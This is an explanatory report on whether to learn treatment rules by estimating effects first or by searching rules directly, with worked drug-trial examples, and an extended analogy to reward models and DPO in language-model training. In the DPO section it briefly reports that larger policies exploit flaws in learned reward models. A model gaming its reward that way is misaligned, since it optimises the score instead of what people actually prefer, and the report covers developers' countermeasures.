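# Predicting effects first or learning the decision directly: treatment rules, reward models and direct preference optimisation

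## Two routes from data to decisions

A treatment rule, or policy, is a function that assigns an action to each case based on what the decision-maker knows about it. A hospital's rule might use a patient's age and test results to decide whether to give a drug, and a retailer's might use a customer's purchase history to decide whether to send a coupon. Researchers in medicine, economics and marketing learn such rules from data by two routes. In *predict-then-decide*, they estimate how much each person would gain from the treatment, then treat those whose estimated gain is positive. In *direct policy learning*, they search a set of candidate rules for the one with the best estimated results, without estimating each person's gain. Developers of large language models face a choice that looks similar when they train a model on human preferences. They can first fit a second model that scores responses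 and then optimise the language model against those scores, or they can fit the language model to the preferences in one step, by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### One trial, two analysts

Suppose that 1,000 patients enter a trial of a new drug and a coin toss decides who gets it. The researchers record four characteristics of each patient, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and later a health score. The drug's effect on the score equals the second characteristic minus 0.5, though the researchers don't know this. The drug helps patients whose second characteristic is above 0.5 and harms those below, but its average effect is zero, so researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that the drug is useless. The tutorial chapter *Policy Learning I* simulates a dataset with the same structure, but with an unnamed treatment instead of a drug, and applies both routes to it.

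Two analysts, Ana and Ben, each take one of the routes. Ana predicts first. She uses half of the patients to fit a flexible regression of the health score on the characteristics and the treatment. For each of the other 500, she predicts the score with and without the drug, and she treats those whose predicted score is better with it. Ben wants a rule that a doctor could follow from a card on the wall, so he decides in advance to use a decision tree with only two layers of yes-or-no questions. A computer then searches such trees for the one with the highest estimated average outcome. The chosen tree splits first on the fourth characteristic, even though it has no bearing on the effect. If that characteristic is 0.49 or less, the tree assigns the drug to patients whose second characteristic exceeds 0.507. Otherwise, it assigns the drug to those whose second characteristic exceeds 0.462.

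On the 500 patients held back, the estimated average health score is 0.156 under Ana's rule and 0.157 under Ben's, each with a standard error of 0.013, so there is no meaningful difference. The two rules can still make different decisions for individual patients. Ben's tree gives the drug to some patients who are slightly harmed by it, such as one with a second characteristic of 0.48 and a fourth of 0.7.

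### What the analysts are looking for

Each patient has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the score that the patient would have with the drug, and Y(0), the score without it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference. Nobody ever sees it, since the patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the most that data can offer is an average over similar patients. With X for the recorded characteristics, the *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is

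τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the average gain from treatment among people with characteristics x. In the simulated trial, τ(x) is the second characteristic minus 0.5. Ana is estimating this function.

Ben is after something else, the *policy value*: the average outcome if doctors treated everyone as the rule says. Let π(x) be the probability that rule π gives the drug to a patient with characteristics x, which for most rules is simply 0 or 1. Then

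V(π) = E[π(X)Y(1) + (1 − π(X))Y(0)].

*Regret* is the value of the best available rule minus the value of the rule that the analyst learned. How demanding this standard is depends on which rules count as available. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) measures regret against the best rule of any kind, but an analyst confined to small trees might fairly use the best small tree instead.

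The simulation's formula is public, so we can calculate the highest value any rule could achieve. Treating exactly the patients above the midpoint achieves this maximum, 0.125. Ben's tree makes the wrong choice for about 2.3% of patients, all close to the midpoint, where the drug does little either way, so the tree's regret is less than 0.0004. The estimates of 0.156 and 0.157 are too high because the held-back half happened to contain patients who did well. An estimated policy value has sampling error even on fresh data.

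All of these quantities involve outcomes that nobody observed, so the data can reveal them only under certain conditions. Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, give the standard three:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of a patient who took the drug is that patient's Y(1), and the recorded outcome of one who did not is Y(0). One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.
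- **Overlap.** For patients of every kind, both options have some chance of occurring. The *propensity score* e(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x gets the drug, lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- **No unmeasured confounding**, also called ignorability. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the drug is unrelated to their potential outcomes.

Under these conditions, the average of Y(1) among all patients of type x equals μ₁(x), the average recorded outcome among patients of that type who took the drug. Likewise, the average of Y(0) equals μ₀(x), the average recorded outcome among those who did not take it. Therefore τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), which an analyst can estimate from the records.

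Assigning treatment by coin toss secures overlap and rules out confounding by design, but hospital records guarantee neither. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of patients hospitalised with acute heart failure whose kidneys then began to fail. Doctors disagree about how much diuretic to give such patients, because the drug relieves congestion but can leave the organs with too little blood. If doctors chose doses partly for reasons that were not recorded, patients on different doses differ in ways that no analyst can correct for. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can rule out hidden confounding, and that the resulting bias can persist however large the sample. This problem affects Ana and Ben equally. Searching directly for a rule does not avoid it, because the estimated value of each candidate rule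 is also biased.

### Why the true effect would make the routes agree

The two targets are closer than they look. Rearranging the terms of the policy value gives

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)(Y(1) − Y(0))],

and averaging the second term within each group of patients who share the same characteristics gives

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)].

The first part is the average outcome if nobody took the drug. It is a constant, the same for every rule. A rule can raise its value only through the second part, which adds up τ(x) over the patients it treats. Treating a patient with a positive τ(x) adds to the sum and treating one with a negative τ(x) subtracts from it, so the best rule treats exactly those with τ(x) above 0. (Patients at exactly 0 make no difference. If the treatment has a cost in the same units as the outcome, the threshold moves from 0 to that cost.)

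By the same formula, each patient whom a rule handles wrongly loses the size of that patient's τ(x), and regret against the best possible rule is the average of these losses over the whole population. This is why Ben's misplaced thresholds added almost no regret.

So if Ana and Ben both knew τ, and Ben's set of rules included the right one, they would treat the same people. If they treat different people, it must be because they make different errors when estimating from limited data, or because they have restricted themselves to models or rules too simple to contain the truth. A model class is *well specified* if it contains the truth and *misspecified* if it doesn't. Frauen and colleagues prove that under misspecification, the most accurate available estimate of τ can lead to a worse rule than a less accurate estimate from the same class, and that more data does not fix this.

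### How each route works

Predict-then-decide begins with regression. The analyst may fit one model for treated patients and another for untreated ones, then subtract their predictions. This is flexible, but each model is fitted to only part of the data. A single model with the treatment as an input uses all the data, but it may give the treatment too little weight when other predictors are stronger, which shrinks every estimated effect towards zero. Other methods, such as the causal forest, target the effect itself. A causal forest averages many trees that split patients by how differently they respond to treatment. Every method produces an estimate τ̂(x), and the treatment rule compares it with zero or with the cost of treatment. The analyst then estimates the rule's value on patients not used in the fitting, because a rule looks better than it is on the data that produced it.

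Estimating an effect for every patient makes it possible to withhold a recommendation when the estimate is too uncertain. Gutman and colleagues put an interval around each estimate, and when the interval includes both benefit and harm, their system leaves the choice to the doctor.

Direct policy learning begins with the set of permitted rules, usually written Π. The set may reflect a budget, a ban on using certain personal characteristics, or a wish for rules that people can read. Next the analyst gives each patient two scores, Γ₁ and Γ₀, as estimates of how that patient would fare with and without the drug. The learned rule is the member of Π with the highest average score when each patient contributes the score for the action that the rule chooses:

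π̂ = the rule in Π that maximises (1/n) Σ [π(xᵢ)Γᵢ₁ + (1 − π(xᵢ))Γᵢ₀].

The search for the best rule depends only on the difference between each patient's two scores. The sign of the difference indicates which action looks better for that patient, and its size indicates how much the choice matters. The search is therefore a classification problem with weighted cases, which ordinary classification software can solve. Fernández-Loría and Provost trace this connection to work by Zadrozny in 2003.

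The scores can come from an outcome model, with Γ₁ = μ̂₁(x) and Γ₀ = μ̂₀(x), but then any error in the model directly affects the choice of rule. *Inverse-propensity* scores need no outcome model. They divide the recorded outcome by the probability that the patient would get the treatment actually received. If only a quarter of frail patients get the drug, each frail patient who got it counts four times, representing three others who did not. The resulting averages are unbiased if the propensities are correct, but they are noisy, especially where a propensity is close to zero and a few patients represent many others.

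*Doubly robust* scores combine the two ideas:

Γ₁ = μ̂₁(x) + (A / ê(x)) · (Y − μ̂₁(x)),

Γ₀ = μ̂₀(x) + ((1 − A) / (1 − ê(x))) · (Y − μ̂₀(x)),

where A is 1 for a patient who took the drug and 0 otherwise. Each score starts from the model's prediction. For the treatment that the patient actually received, it adds the model's error, weighted up to stand for similar patients who received the other one. If the outcome model is right, the errors average out to zero; if the model is wrong but the propensities are right, the weighted errors correct it. Either one being right is enough, hence the name.

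Suppose a patient in a fifty-fifty trial has a predicted score of 0.6 with the drug and 0.5 without it. The patient takes the drug and scores 0.8. Then Γ₁ is 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.0 and Γ₀ stays at 0.5, a difference of 0.5, although the model predicted an effect of only 0.1. Most of that gap is chance variation in this one patient's outcome. *Policy Learning I* therefore warns against treating a patient just because their Γ₁ is larger than their Γ₀. The Γ scores are meant to be averaged, and Ben's search is safe only because each tree pools hundreds of them.

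The direct route can still involve prediction, as the formulas show. Ben may fit the same outcome models as Ana, but he uses them to compare whole rules, so he maximises the quantity he cares about.

Sources disagree about which route gives the more intelligible result. Frauen and colleagues call directly learned policies black boxes, and value effect estimates because a doctor can check them against medical knowledge and weigh them against side effects. *Policy Learning I* recommends small trees for their transparency. Both have a point, because Ben's tree is easy to follow but doesn't show how much a patient stands to gain.

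Frauen and colleagues, like much of the literature on treatment effects, use "two-stage" for a particular way of estimating the CATE. In the first stage, the analyst fits the outcome models and the propensity score, called *nuisance functions* because they are needed only to estimate the effect. In the second, a further regression predicts the effect from the patient's characteristics, for instance by fitting the differences between doubly robust scores. This extra regression often helps because the effect, which is a difference between outcomes, tends to be a simpler function than the outcomes themselves. Both stages are part of prediction, and the decision comes afterwards. From here on, this report uses "two-stage" only to mean predicting effects and then deciding.

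### The choice for language models

A language model is also a policy. The case x is a prompt, the action y is a response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. This setting differs from the drug trial in two major ways. First, the possible responses are practically unlimited, so any dataset includes only a tiny fraction of them. Second, the data contain no outcomes measured on a scale. A typical record is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt, a response y⁺ that a person preferred, and a response y⁻ that the person rejected.

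To get from comparisons to something that a policy can maximise, researchers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A difference in reward resembles a treatment effect, which is also a difference between two options for the same case.

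Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, set out the two ways of using such data side by side. The *reward-model pipeline*, or two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), starts by fitting a *reward model* r̂, commonly a language model adapted to output a single number. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable, by minimising

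−E[log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))].

The second stage trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying too far from the *reference policy* π_ref, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the responses y come from the policy in training. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy must earn about 0.23 points of extra reward to pay for the change. The optimisation is by reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls this a two-stage procedure that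 separates reward estimation from policy optimisation, and Ana could describe her own work in nearly the same words.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model and, in its original form, no reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy to minimise

−E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))].

Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the solution to the KL-penalised problem. It is the reward model's loss with r̂(x, y) replaced by the *implicit reward*, which is β times the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. Training pushes the implicit reward of the preferred response above that of the rejected one. To express a 73% preference with β at 0.1, the policy has to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over a response of 500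 tokens (words or pieces of words), that factor comes to 2% per token.

Developers' reports from 2026 show reward models and DPO both in use, often in one training run and alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's eight-stage recipe, which ends with reinforcement learning against a Bradley–Terry reward model. They chose this over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own responses rather than a fixed dataset, and put it last because a learned reward is especially easy to game. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit flaws in the reward model, so NVIDIA used a much bigger reward model that compares two responses at a time. *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, uses DPO for its preference stage, with over 200,000 pairs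 judged by another language model. *Thomson* (2026) uses DPO as a low-compute start before reinforcement learning, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses it afterwards. Some developers combine the two methods. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral used a reward model to rank two fresh responses from the current policy and a modified DPO loss to learn from the ranking. This aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than DPO on fixed data.

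The reward-model pipeline therefore clearly corresponds to Ana's method. Whether DPO corresponds to Ben's is less clear. Ben maximises an estimate of policy value, but the DPO loss contains no such estimate; a policy lowers the loss by correctly predicting which response people preferred. If both pipelines start from the same preference pairs, do they arrive at different policies for the same reasons that Ana and Ben may treat different patients, or is DPO a second way of doing what Ana does?

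## Why a better effect estimate can give a worse decision

Suppose Ana and Ben both have unlimited data, so every average they compute is exact and only misspecification can cause errors. Misspecification can still make Ana's rule worse than Ben's, even when her model estimates the effect as accurately as any model of its kind could.

### A straight line through three groups

A second drug trial enrols equal numbers of patients with mild, moderate and severe disease, which the researchers code as x = 0, 1 and 2. The drug lowers the health score of mild and moderate patients by 1 point and raises the score of severe patients by 8. The best rule is to treat only the severe patients. They make up a third of the population, so this rule gains an average of 8/3, or about 2.67, points per person over treating nobody.

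Ana models the effect as a straight line in x. With three groups she could compare averages within each group, but real records have dozens of characteristics, and analysts often choose a linear model to keep the problem manageable or the result easy to explain. She picks the line g with the smallest mean squared error, E[(τ(X) − g(X))²], which is g(x) = −2.5 + 4.5x. The estimated effect is −2.5 for mild patients, 2 for moderate ones and 6.5 for severe ones, so she treats the moderate and severe patients. Her gain is (−1 + 8)/3 = 7/3, about 2.33 points.

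Ben searches among threshold rules, under which doctors treat everyone above some level of severity. Treating everybody gains 2 points per person, treating moderate and severe patients gains 7/3, and treating only severe patients gains 8/3, so he chooses the last. His rule and Ana's differ only on moderate patients, who are a third of the population, so their *decision agreement*, the share of cases in which two rules choose the same action, is two-thirds.

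Ben's rule was open to Ana too. If she lowered her line by 2 points, its prediction for moderate patients would drop to zero and she would no longer treat them. But the lowered line describes the effects less accurately:

| | True effect | Best-fitting line | Same line, 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (x = 0) | −1 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Moderate (x = 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Severe (x = 2) | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
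| Mean squared error | 0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Gain from treating where positive | 8/3 | 7/3 | 8/3 |

No straight line that leads to the right decisions has a mean squared error below 8.5, so Ana's criterion rules them all out.

The error comes from the severe patients' large benefit, even though it was always clear that they should get the drug. If the drug raised their score by 2 points instead of 8, the best line would predict −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and Ana would treat the right people. Raising the benefit from 2 to 8 doesn't change who should get the drug, but it pulls up the severe end of the line, because squared error heavily penalises a line that falls far below 8 there. This also raises the middle of the line from 0 to 2, so Ana now treats the moderate patients.

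### Sign and size

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that this is a general hazard of using effect estimates to make decisions. The right decision depends only on whether the effect is positive or, if treatment has a cost, whether it exceeds that cost. In their example, a firm sends an offer to a customer if doing so would raise the customer's chance of buying by at least 1%. Suppose the true increase for one customer is 5%. An estimate of 20% is far too high, but it still leads the firm to send the offer, which is the right decision. An estimate of 0.5% has a smaller squared error, but it leads the firm to withhold the offer.

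Estimating treatment effects differs from choosing whom to treat much as estimating probabilities differs from classifying cases. A model can classify well with poor probability estimates, or badly with good ones. Choosing whom to treat can also require less data than estimating effects. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) shows that a trial much too small to estimate individual effects can still identify nearly the best people to treat.

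The same argument applies to hidden confounding, which changes a decision only if its bias moves an estimate across the threshold. Advertisers tend to show ads to people who would probably have bought anyway, so estimates from their records overstate what the ads achieve. If the overstatement is greatest for the people whom ads sway most, it moves their estimates further in the right direction. Fernández-Loría and Provost conclude that confounded data can support decisions as well as experimental data can, and sometimes better. However, nobody can tell from the confounded records alone whether the bias is harmless. An experiment can reveal this, and they point out that evaluating a rule usually takes much less data than training an accurate model of effects.

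Fernández-Loría and Provost's most extreme example is a score that does not estimate an effect at all. They used data that the advertising platform Criteo released on nearly 14 million users, a random 85% of whom it had targeted with ads. They fitted one decision tree to predict the effect of the ads on conversions, and another, using only the untargeted 15%, to predict the chance that a user would convert without ads. Choosing users by the second tree's score produced at least as many extra conversions, at any given cost, as choosing them by predicted effect. Such a score can work if the people most likely to buy without ads are also those whom ads sway most, because ranking people by one quantity then ranks them by the other. Conversion rates are also easier to estimate than effects, so limited data may explain part of the result.

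Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that, in theory, unlimited data and a rich enough model would end the conflict between accurate estimates and good decisions. As practical evidence, they cite an earlier study of how to build Spotify playlists to increase listening time. Models that optimised the choice of playlist still outperformed models that estimated effects, even with more than half a billion training observations. It is unclear whether the effect models were too simple or needed still more data, but few analysts will ever have more data than this.

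### Moving the cut-off

Ana could also correct her rule without changing her line, for example by treating only patients whose predicted effect exceeds 4. Any cut-off from 2 up to just under 6.5 gives Ben's rule. Zero is the right cut-off for the true effect, but it may be wrong for a misspecified estimate.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study this problem for decisions based on predicted risk, which are common in medical guidelines. One American guideline, for example, recommends considering preventive medication when a patient's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski first examine a rule's maximum regret across the populations it might face, assuming unlimited data. With a correctly specified risk model and the right thresholds, maximum regret is zero, whatever the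 costs and benefits of treatment. With a misspecified model, it is often above zero and depends on choices that would otherwise not matter. For instance, a misspecified logistic model gives different predicted risks when fitted by least squares than when fitted by maximum likelihood.

A better cut-off helps only if the predictions put patients in roughly the right order. Dominitz and Manski computed worst-case regret for four misspecified models in a population with four types of patient. When any pattern of risk was possible, these models did much worse than the correct one. When risk could only rise or stay level from one type to the next, their worst-case regret was often close to zero with well-chosen thresholds. Ana's problem resembles this second case. The true effects never fall as severity rises, and her predictions rise too, so some cut-off separates the patients she should treat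 from the rest. If the effects were −1, 8 and −1, the best line would predict 2 for every patient, so Ana would treat everyone, and no cut-off could pick out the moderate patients.

The calculations also show that regret is sometimes lower with a limited sample than with unlimited data. With unlimited data, for example, Ana always wrongly treats the moderate patients. In a small trial, her line would vary by chance, and its prediction for these patients would sometimes fall below zero, so she would correctly leave them untreated.

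The natural way to choose the cut-off is to try several and keep the one with the highest estimated policy value. This is a search over rules, so Ana would be partly using Ben's method.

### Putting the decision into the estimate

Frauen and colleagues state the problem formally in their Theorem 4.1. Let G be the class of functions that an analyst may use to estimate the effect, and let g* be the member of G with the smallest squared error. Suppose the analyst treats everyone whose estimated effect is above zero. If the true CATE lies outside G, another member of G can have a larger squared error than g* but give a rule with a higher policy value. In the three-group trial, for example, G is the set of straight lines, and the lowered line leads to better decisions than the best-fitting one.

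The claim is only that such cases exist, and they could be rare or common. A misspecified model can still lead to the right decisions, as Ana's did when the severe patients gained only 2 points. The claim also requires that τ lie outside G, because if τ is in G, then g* is τ itself and gives the best rule.

The remedy that Frauen and colleagues propose is a different target for the regression, which they call the *policy-targeted CATE*. Instead of minimising squared error alone, the analyst looks for the g in G that minimises

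(1 − γ) · E[(τ(X) − g(X))²] − γ · E[1{g(X) > 0} · τ(X)],

where 1{g(X) > 0} is 1 for patients with a positive estimate and 0 for everyone else. The first average is the squared error. The second is the gain from treating the patients with positive estimates. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the analyst is doing ordinary effect estimation, and at 1 only the quality of the decisions counts. If G contains τ, then τ minimises both parts at once, and the new objective brings no improvement.

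In the three-group trial, Ana's original line has an error of 4.5 and a gain of 7/3, while the lowered line has an error of 8.5 and a gain of 8/3. Switching to the lowered line adds 4 to the error and 1/3 to the gain, so it is worthwhile only if γ/3 is greater than 4(1 − γ), which requires γ above 12/13, or about 0.92. This threshold depends on the units of the health score. If the researchers recorded the score in tenths of a point, the errors would grow a hundredfold and the gains only tenfold, and γ would have to exceed 0.99. A γ close to 1 therefore doesn't mean that the analyst is almost ignoring accuracy.

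If γ were exactly 1, the estimates would no longer need to resemble effects. Predictions of 0.001 and 1,000 for the severe patients would be equally good, since both are positive. Frauen and colleagues want estimates that a doctor can still interpret, so they keep some weight on accuracy. But the estimates still need careful interpretation. With γ at 0.95, Ana would tell severe patients to expect a gain of 4.5 points when the truth is 8, and moderate patients to expect no effect when the drug harms them.

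The true τ in this objective is unknown, so a working method has to use the difference between each patient's doubly robust scores instead. The objective is also hard to optimise because a small change in g usually leaves every decision unchanged, so an optimiser can't tell which way to adjust g. Frauen and colleagues therefore replace the abrupt jump at zero with a smooth approximation and train a neural network on the resulting objective.

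They applied the method to the Hillstrom dataset, from a marketing experiment with promotional emails. The *logged policy*, the way the experiment assigned the emails, had an estimated value of 0.1450. Sending emails according to an ordinary CATE estimate (γ = 0) raised this to 0.1738, roughly four-fifths of the total improvement, and setting γ to 0.98 raised it to 0.1805. The final value is about 24% higher than the logged policy's and about 4% higher than the ordinary CATE rule's, according to the figures in the paper's table, although its text describes the 24% as the gain over γ = 0.

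*Profit-Aligned CATE Estimation* (Timoshenko and Waisman, 2025) proposes a similar compromise for firms. Its objective prioritises accuracy for customers whose treatment effect is close to the cost of treatment, because a small error in those estimates can change the decision. Greater accuracy for customers with extreme effects would rarely change it. Predict-then-decide and direct policy learning are limiting cases of this objective.

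They also show that a firm can recover effect estimates from a policy trained only to maximise profit, if the training included an entropy penalty, which discourages treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1. If τ is the effect of treating a customer, after costs, and β is the weight on the penalty, the best probability of treating that customer is π = σ(τ/β), where σ is the logistic function. Solving for the effect gives τ = β log(π / (1 − π)), so the firm can calculate the effects from the policy's probabilities, much as DPO's implicit reward comes from a language model's probabilities.

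### When direct policy learning is a regression

Least squares led Ana to the wrong rule, yet Ben's search is a least-squares problem too. Kato (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Empirical Welfare Maximization and Conditional Average Treatment Effect*, proves this in a few lines. (Welfare maximisation is the economists' name for direct policy learning.) Take any rule π that either treats a patient or doesn't, and write it as g(x) = 2π(x) − 1, so that g is +1 for the patients it treats and −1 for the others. Let Δ stand for Y(1) − Y(0), a patient's own treatment effect. Now use g as if it were a prediction of Δ and expand its squared error:

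E[(Δ − g(X))²] = E[Δ²] − 2E[g(X)Δ] + E[g(X)²].

The first term is the same for every rule, and so is the last, because g is always −1 or +1 and so g² = 1. Only the middle term varies, so the rule with the smallest squared error is the one with the largest E[g(X)Δ]. Substituting 2π − 1 for g turns E[g(X)Δ] into 2E[π(X)Δ] − E[Δ], and E[π(X)Δ] is the only part of the policy value that depends on the rule. The rule with the smallest squared error therefore also has the highest policy value. Kato shows that the same holds in a finite sample if inverse-propensity estimates replace Δ.

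The three-group trial confirms it. The table gives the squared error against τ(x), which differs from the error against Δ only by a constant:

| Patients treated | g for x = 0, 1, 2 | Mean squared error | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1, −1 | 81/3 | 0 |
| All | +1, +1, +1 | 57/3 | 6/3 |
| Moderate and severe | −1, +1, +1 | 53/3 | 7/3 |
| Severe only | −1, −1, +1 | 49/3 | 8/3 |

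In every row, the squared error equals 27 minus four times the gain, so the two columns rank the rules identically. All of these errors are far larger than the 4.5 for Ana's line. Ben's rule predicts the drug's effect very badly, giving 1 for patients who gain 8, but it is still the best rule. Dominitz and Manski mention a closely related result, that minimising the number of misclassified cases is the same as least squares with predictions that can only be 0 or 1.

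Kato's conclusion that the distinction between the two routes "collapses" holds only while g is confined to −1 and +1. Analysts who predict first fit a regression that can take any value and apply the threshold afterwards. E[g(X)²] is then no longer constant. It penalises large predictions, and the best fit has to balance that penalty against how well g matches the size of the effects. This is how the severe patients' 8 points could change Ana's decision about the moderate ones. Kato defines the predict-then-decide rule using a separate class of regression functions without the restriction, so the theorem doesn't apply to that rule. It describes Ben's method in the language of regression.

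Kato's extension to rules that treat patients with some probability shows how the squared term can change the decision. The analyst now maximises V(π) − λE[(2π(X) − 1)²], where the penalty discourages probabilities near 0 or 1. This too is equivalent to a least-squares problem. Suppose the probability of treatment must be a straight line in severity. With a tiny λ, the best probabilities in the three-group trial are 0%, 50% and 100%. With λ = 2, they are about 34%, 63% and 91%. The corresponding g is exactly Ana's line divided by 8, and the moderate patients are again more likely than not to get a drug that harms them.

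Restricting g to −1 and +1 also makes Ben's search slow. Finding the best rule is NP-hard for many classes of rules, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Recasting the search as least squares lets analysts use ordinary regression tools, but g still has to jump between two values, and Kato acknowledges that the difficulty generally remains. Letting g vary freely would remove the difficulty, but the least-squares problem would no longer be equivalent to finding the best rule.

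*Causal-Policy Forest for End-to-End Policy Learning* (Kato, 2025) uses the result to modify the causal forest. Each tree in an ordinary causal forest splits patients into final groups, called leaves, so that the average effect in each leaf is an accurate estimate for its members. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to maximising the average squared leaf effect. Kato's trees maximise the average absolute leaf effect instead, and each tree recommends treatment in leaves where the effect is zero or above.

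The change matters when the tree can make only a few splits. Suppose the effects in the three severity groups are −1, 2 and 10, and the tree can split only once. The ordinary criterion separates the severe patients, whose effect differs most from the others. Mild and moderate patients then share a leaf with an average effect of 0.5, so the analyst treats everybody and gains 11/3 points per person. Under Kato's criterion, that split scores no higher than not splitting, because both leaves lead to the same decision. The tree separates the mild patients instead, and leaving them untreated raises the gain to 4.

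Kato tested the method on 10,000 simulated patients with ten characteristics, two of which influenced the treatment effect. The causal-policy forest reached a policy value of 0.173, compared with 0.183 for the best possible rule and 0.125 for a two-layer policy tree. The X-learner estimates effects from separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients, and treating patients with a positive estimate gave a policy value of 0.083. The comparison leaves out an ordinary causal forest with a threshold at zero, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the new splitting criterion and how much from using a forest.

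## Which route needs less data

With unlimited data, only a misspecified model could lead Ana to a worse rule than Ben's. With limited data, both analysts also make chance errors, and neither can do well without assuming something about the patients. *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) cites a 2009 result by Stoye that if patients differ on a continuous characteristic and the effect may vary with it in any way, worst-case regret doesn't fall as the sample grows. This is because even patients who are almost identical may respond quite differently. For more data to help, an analyst has to restrict either the rules, as Ben does, or the ways in which the effect can vary, as Ana does.

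### What the direct route guarantees

Ben picks the rule π̂ with the highest estimated value, V̂. If π* is the truly best rule in his set Π, his regret is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimated value. The other two brackets are errors in estimating a rule's value. Ben's regret is therefore at most twice the largest such error for any rule in Π.

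The estimated value of a single rule is an average over n patients, so its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and quadrupling the number of patients halves it. The largest error among many rules is bigger, because a large set is more likely to include a rule that looks good by chance. The increase depends on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of Π, which is the largest number of patients for whom the rules can produce every possible pattern of treatment. Rules that treat everyone above some level of severity have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can treat the less sick of two patients without also treating the sicker one.

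In *Who Should Be Treated?*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) prove that if the analyst knows the propensity scores, as in a trial, regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate across all the populations they allow. The analyst needs no model of the effect, and the rate holds even when the effect is too complicated to estimate that accurately.

With hospital records the propensities are unknown, and Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound generally shrinks more slowly. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) use doubly robust scores to recover the faster rate, with regret at most of order √(VC/n). They compute each patient's score from models fitted to other patients, which is called *cross-fitting*. The outcome and propensity models can both be fairly inaccurate, because the product of their errors, rather than each error, has to shrink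 faster than 1/√n. The proof also requires propensities bounded away from 0 and 1, and an exact search for the best rule. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey, compares the two results and finds the same leading dependence on rule complexity and sample size.

Athey and Wager calculate that each extra layer of a decision tree roughly doubles its complexity, so Ben would need about twice as many patients to keep the same guarantee. Extra characteristics increase the number of patients he needs much less, because complexity grows only with the logarithm of the number of characteristics.

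These guarantees compare Ben's rule with the best rule in Π, which may itself treat many people wrongly.

### Why small errors in the effect cost so little

The case for prediction starts from the earlier result that a wrong decision costs the size of the patient's effect. If Ana treats everyone with a positive estimate τ̂(x), her regret against the best possible rule is

E[|τ(X)| · 1{τ̂(X) and τ(X) have different signs}].

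Suppose that none of her estimates is off by more than δ. An estimate can then have the wrong sign only if the true effect is no larger than δ, since otherwise the error couldn't carry it across zero. So her mistakes are confined to patients with small effects, and each mistake costs at most δ:

regret ≤ δ · P(0 < |τ(X)| ≤ δ).

The remaining question is how many patients have effects that close to zero. The *margin condition* limits their share to Cδ^α for some constant C and exponent α, which gives

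regret ≤ Cδ^(1+α).

In the simulated trial, effects are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so a share 2δ of patients have effects within δ of zero, and α is 1. If Ana's estimates are accurate to within 0.1, at most 20% of patients are at risk of a wrong decision and her regret is at most 0.02. Halving the error halves both the share of patients at risk and the largest possible loss from each mistake, so the limit on her regret falls to 0.005.

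A larger α means fewer patients have effects near zero. At α = 0, the condition imposes no restriction, and regret is only guaranteed to shrink as fast as δ. At the other extreme, if every effect is at least 1 point in either direction, all the decisions are correct whenever δ is below 1.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) used a margin condition to show that estimating probabilities and then applying a cut-off can learn a classifier very fast. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) extends the idea to a wider family of decisions, such as choosing a route through a road network when travel times depend on the weather. It replaces the fixed limit δ with a requirement that large errors become very unlikely at almost every x. Requiring only a small average error would give a weaker guarantee, because the errors might be concentrated among the patients whose decisions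 are close.

### A faster way to find a threshold

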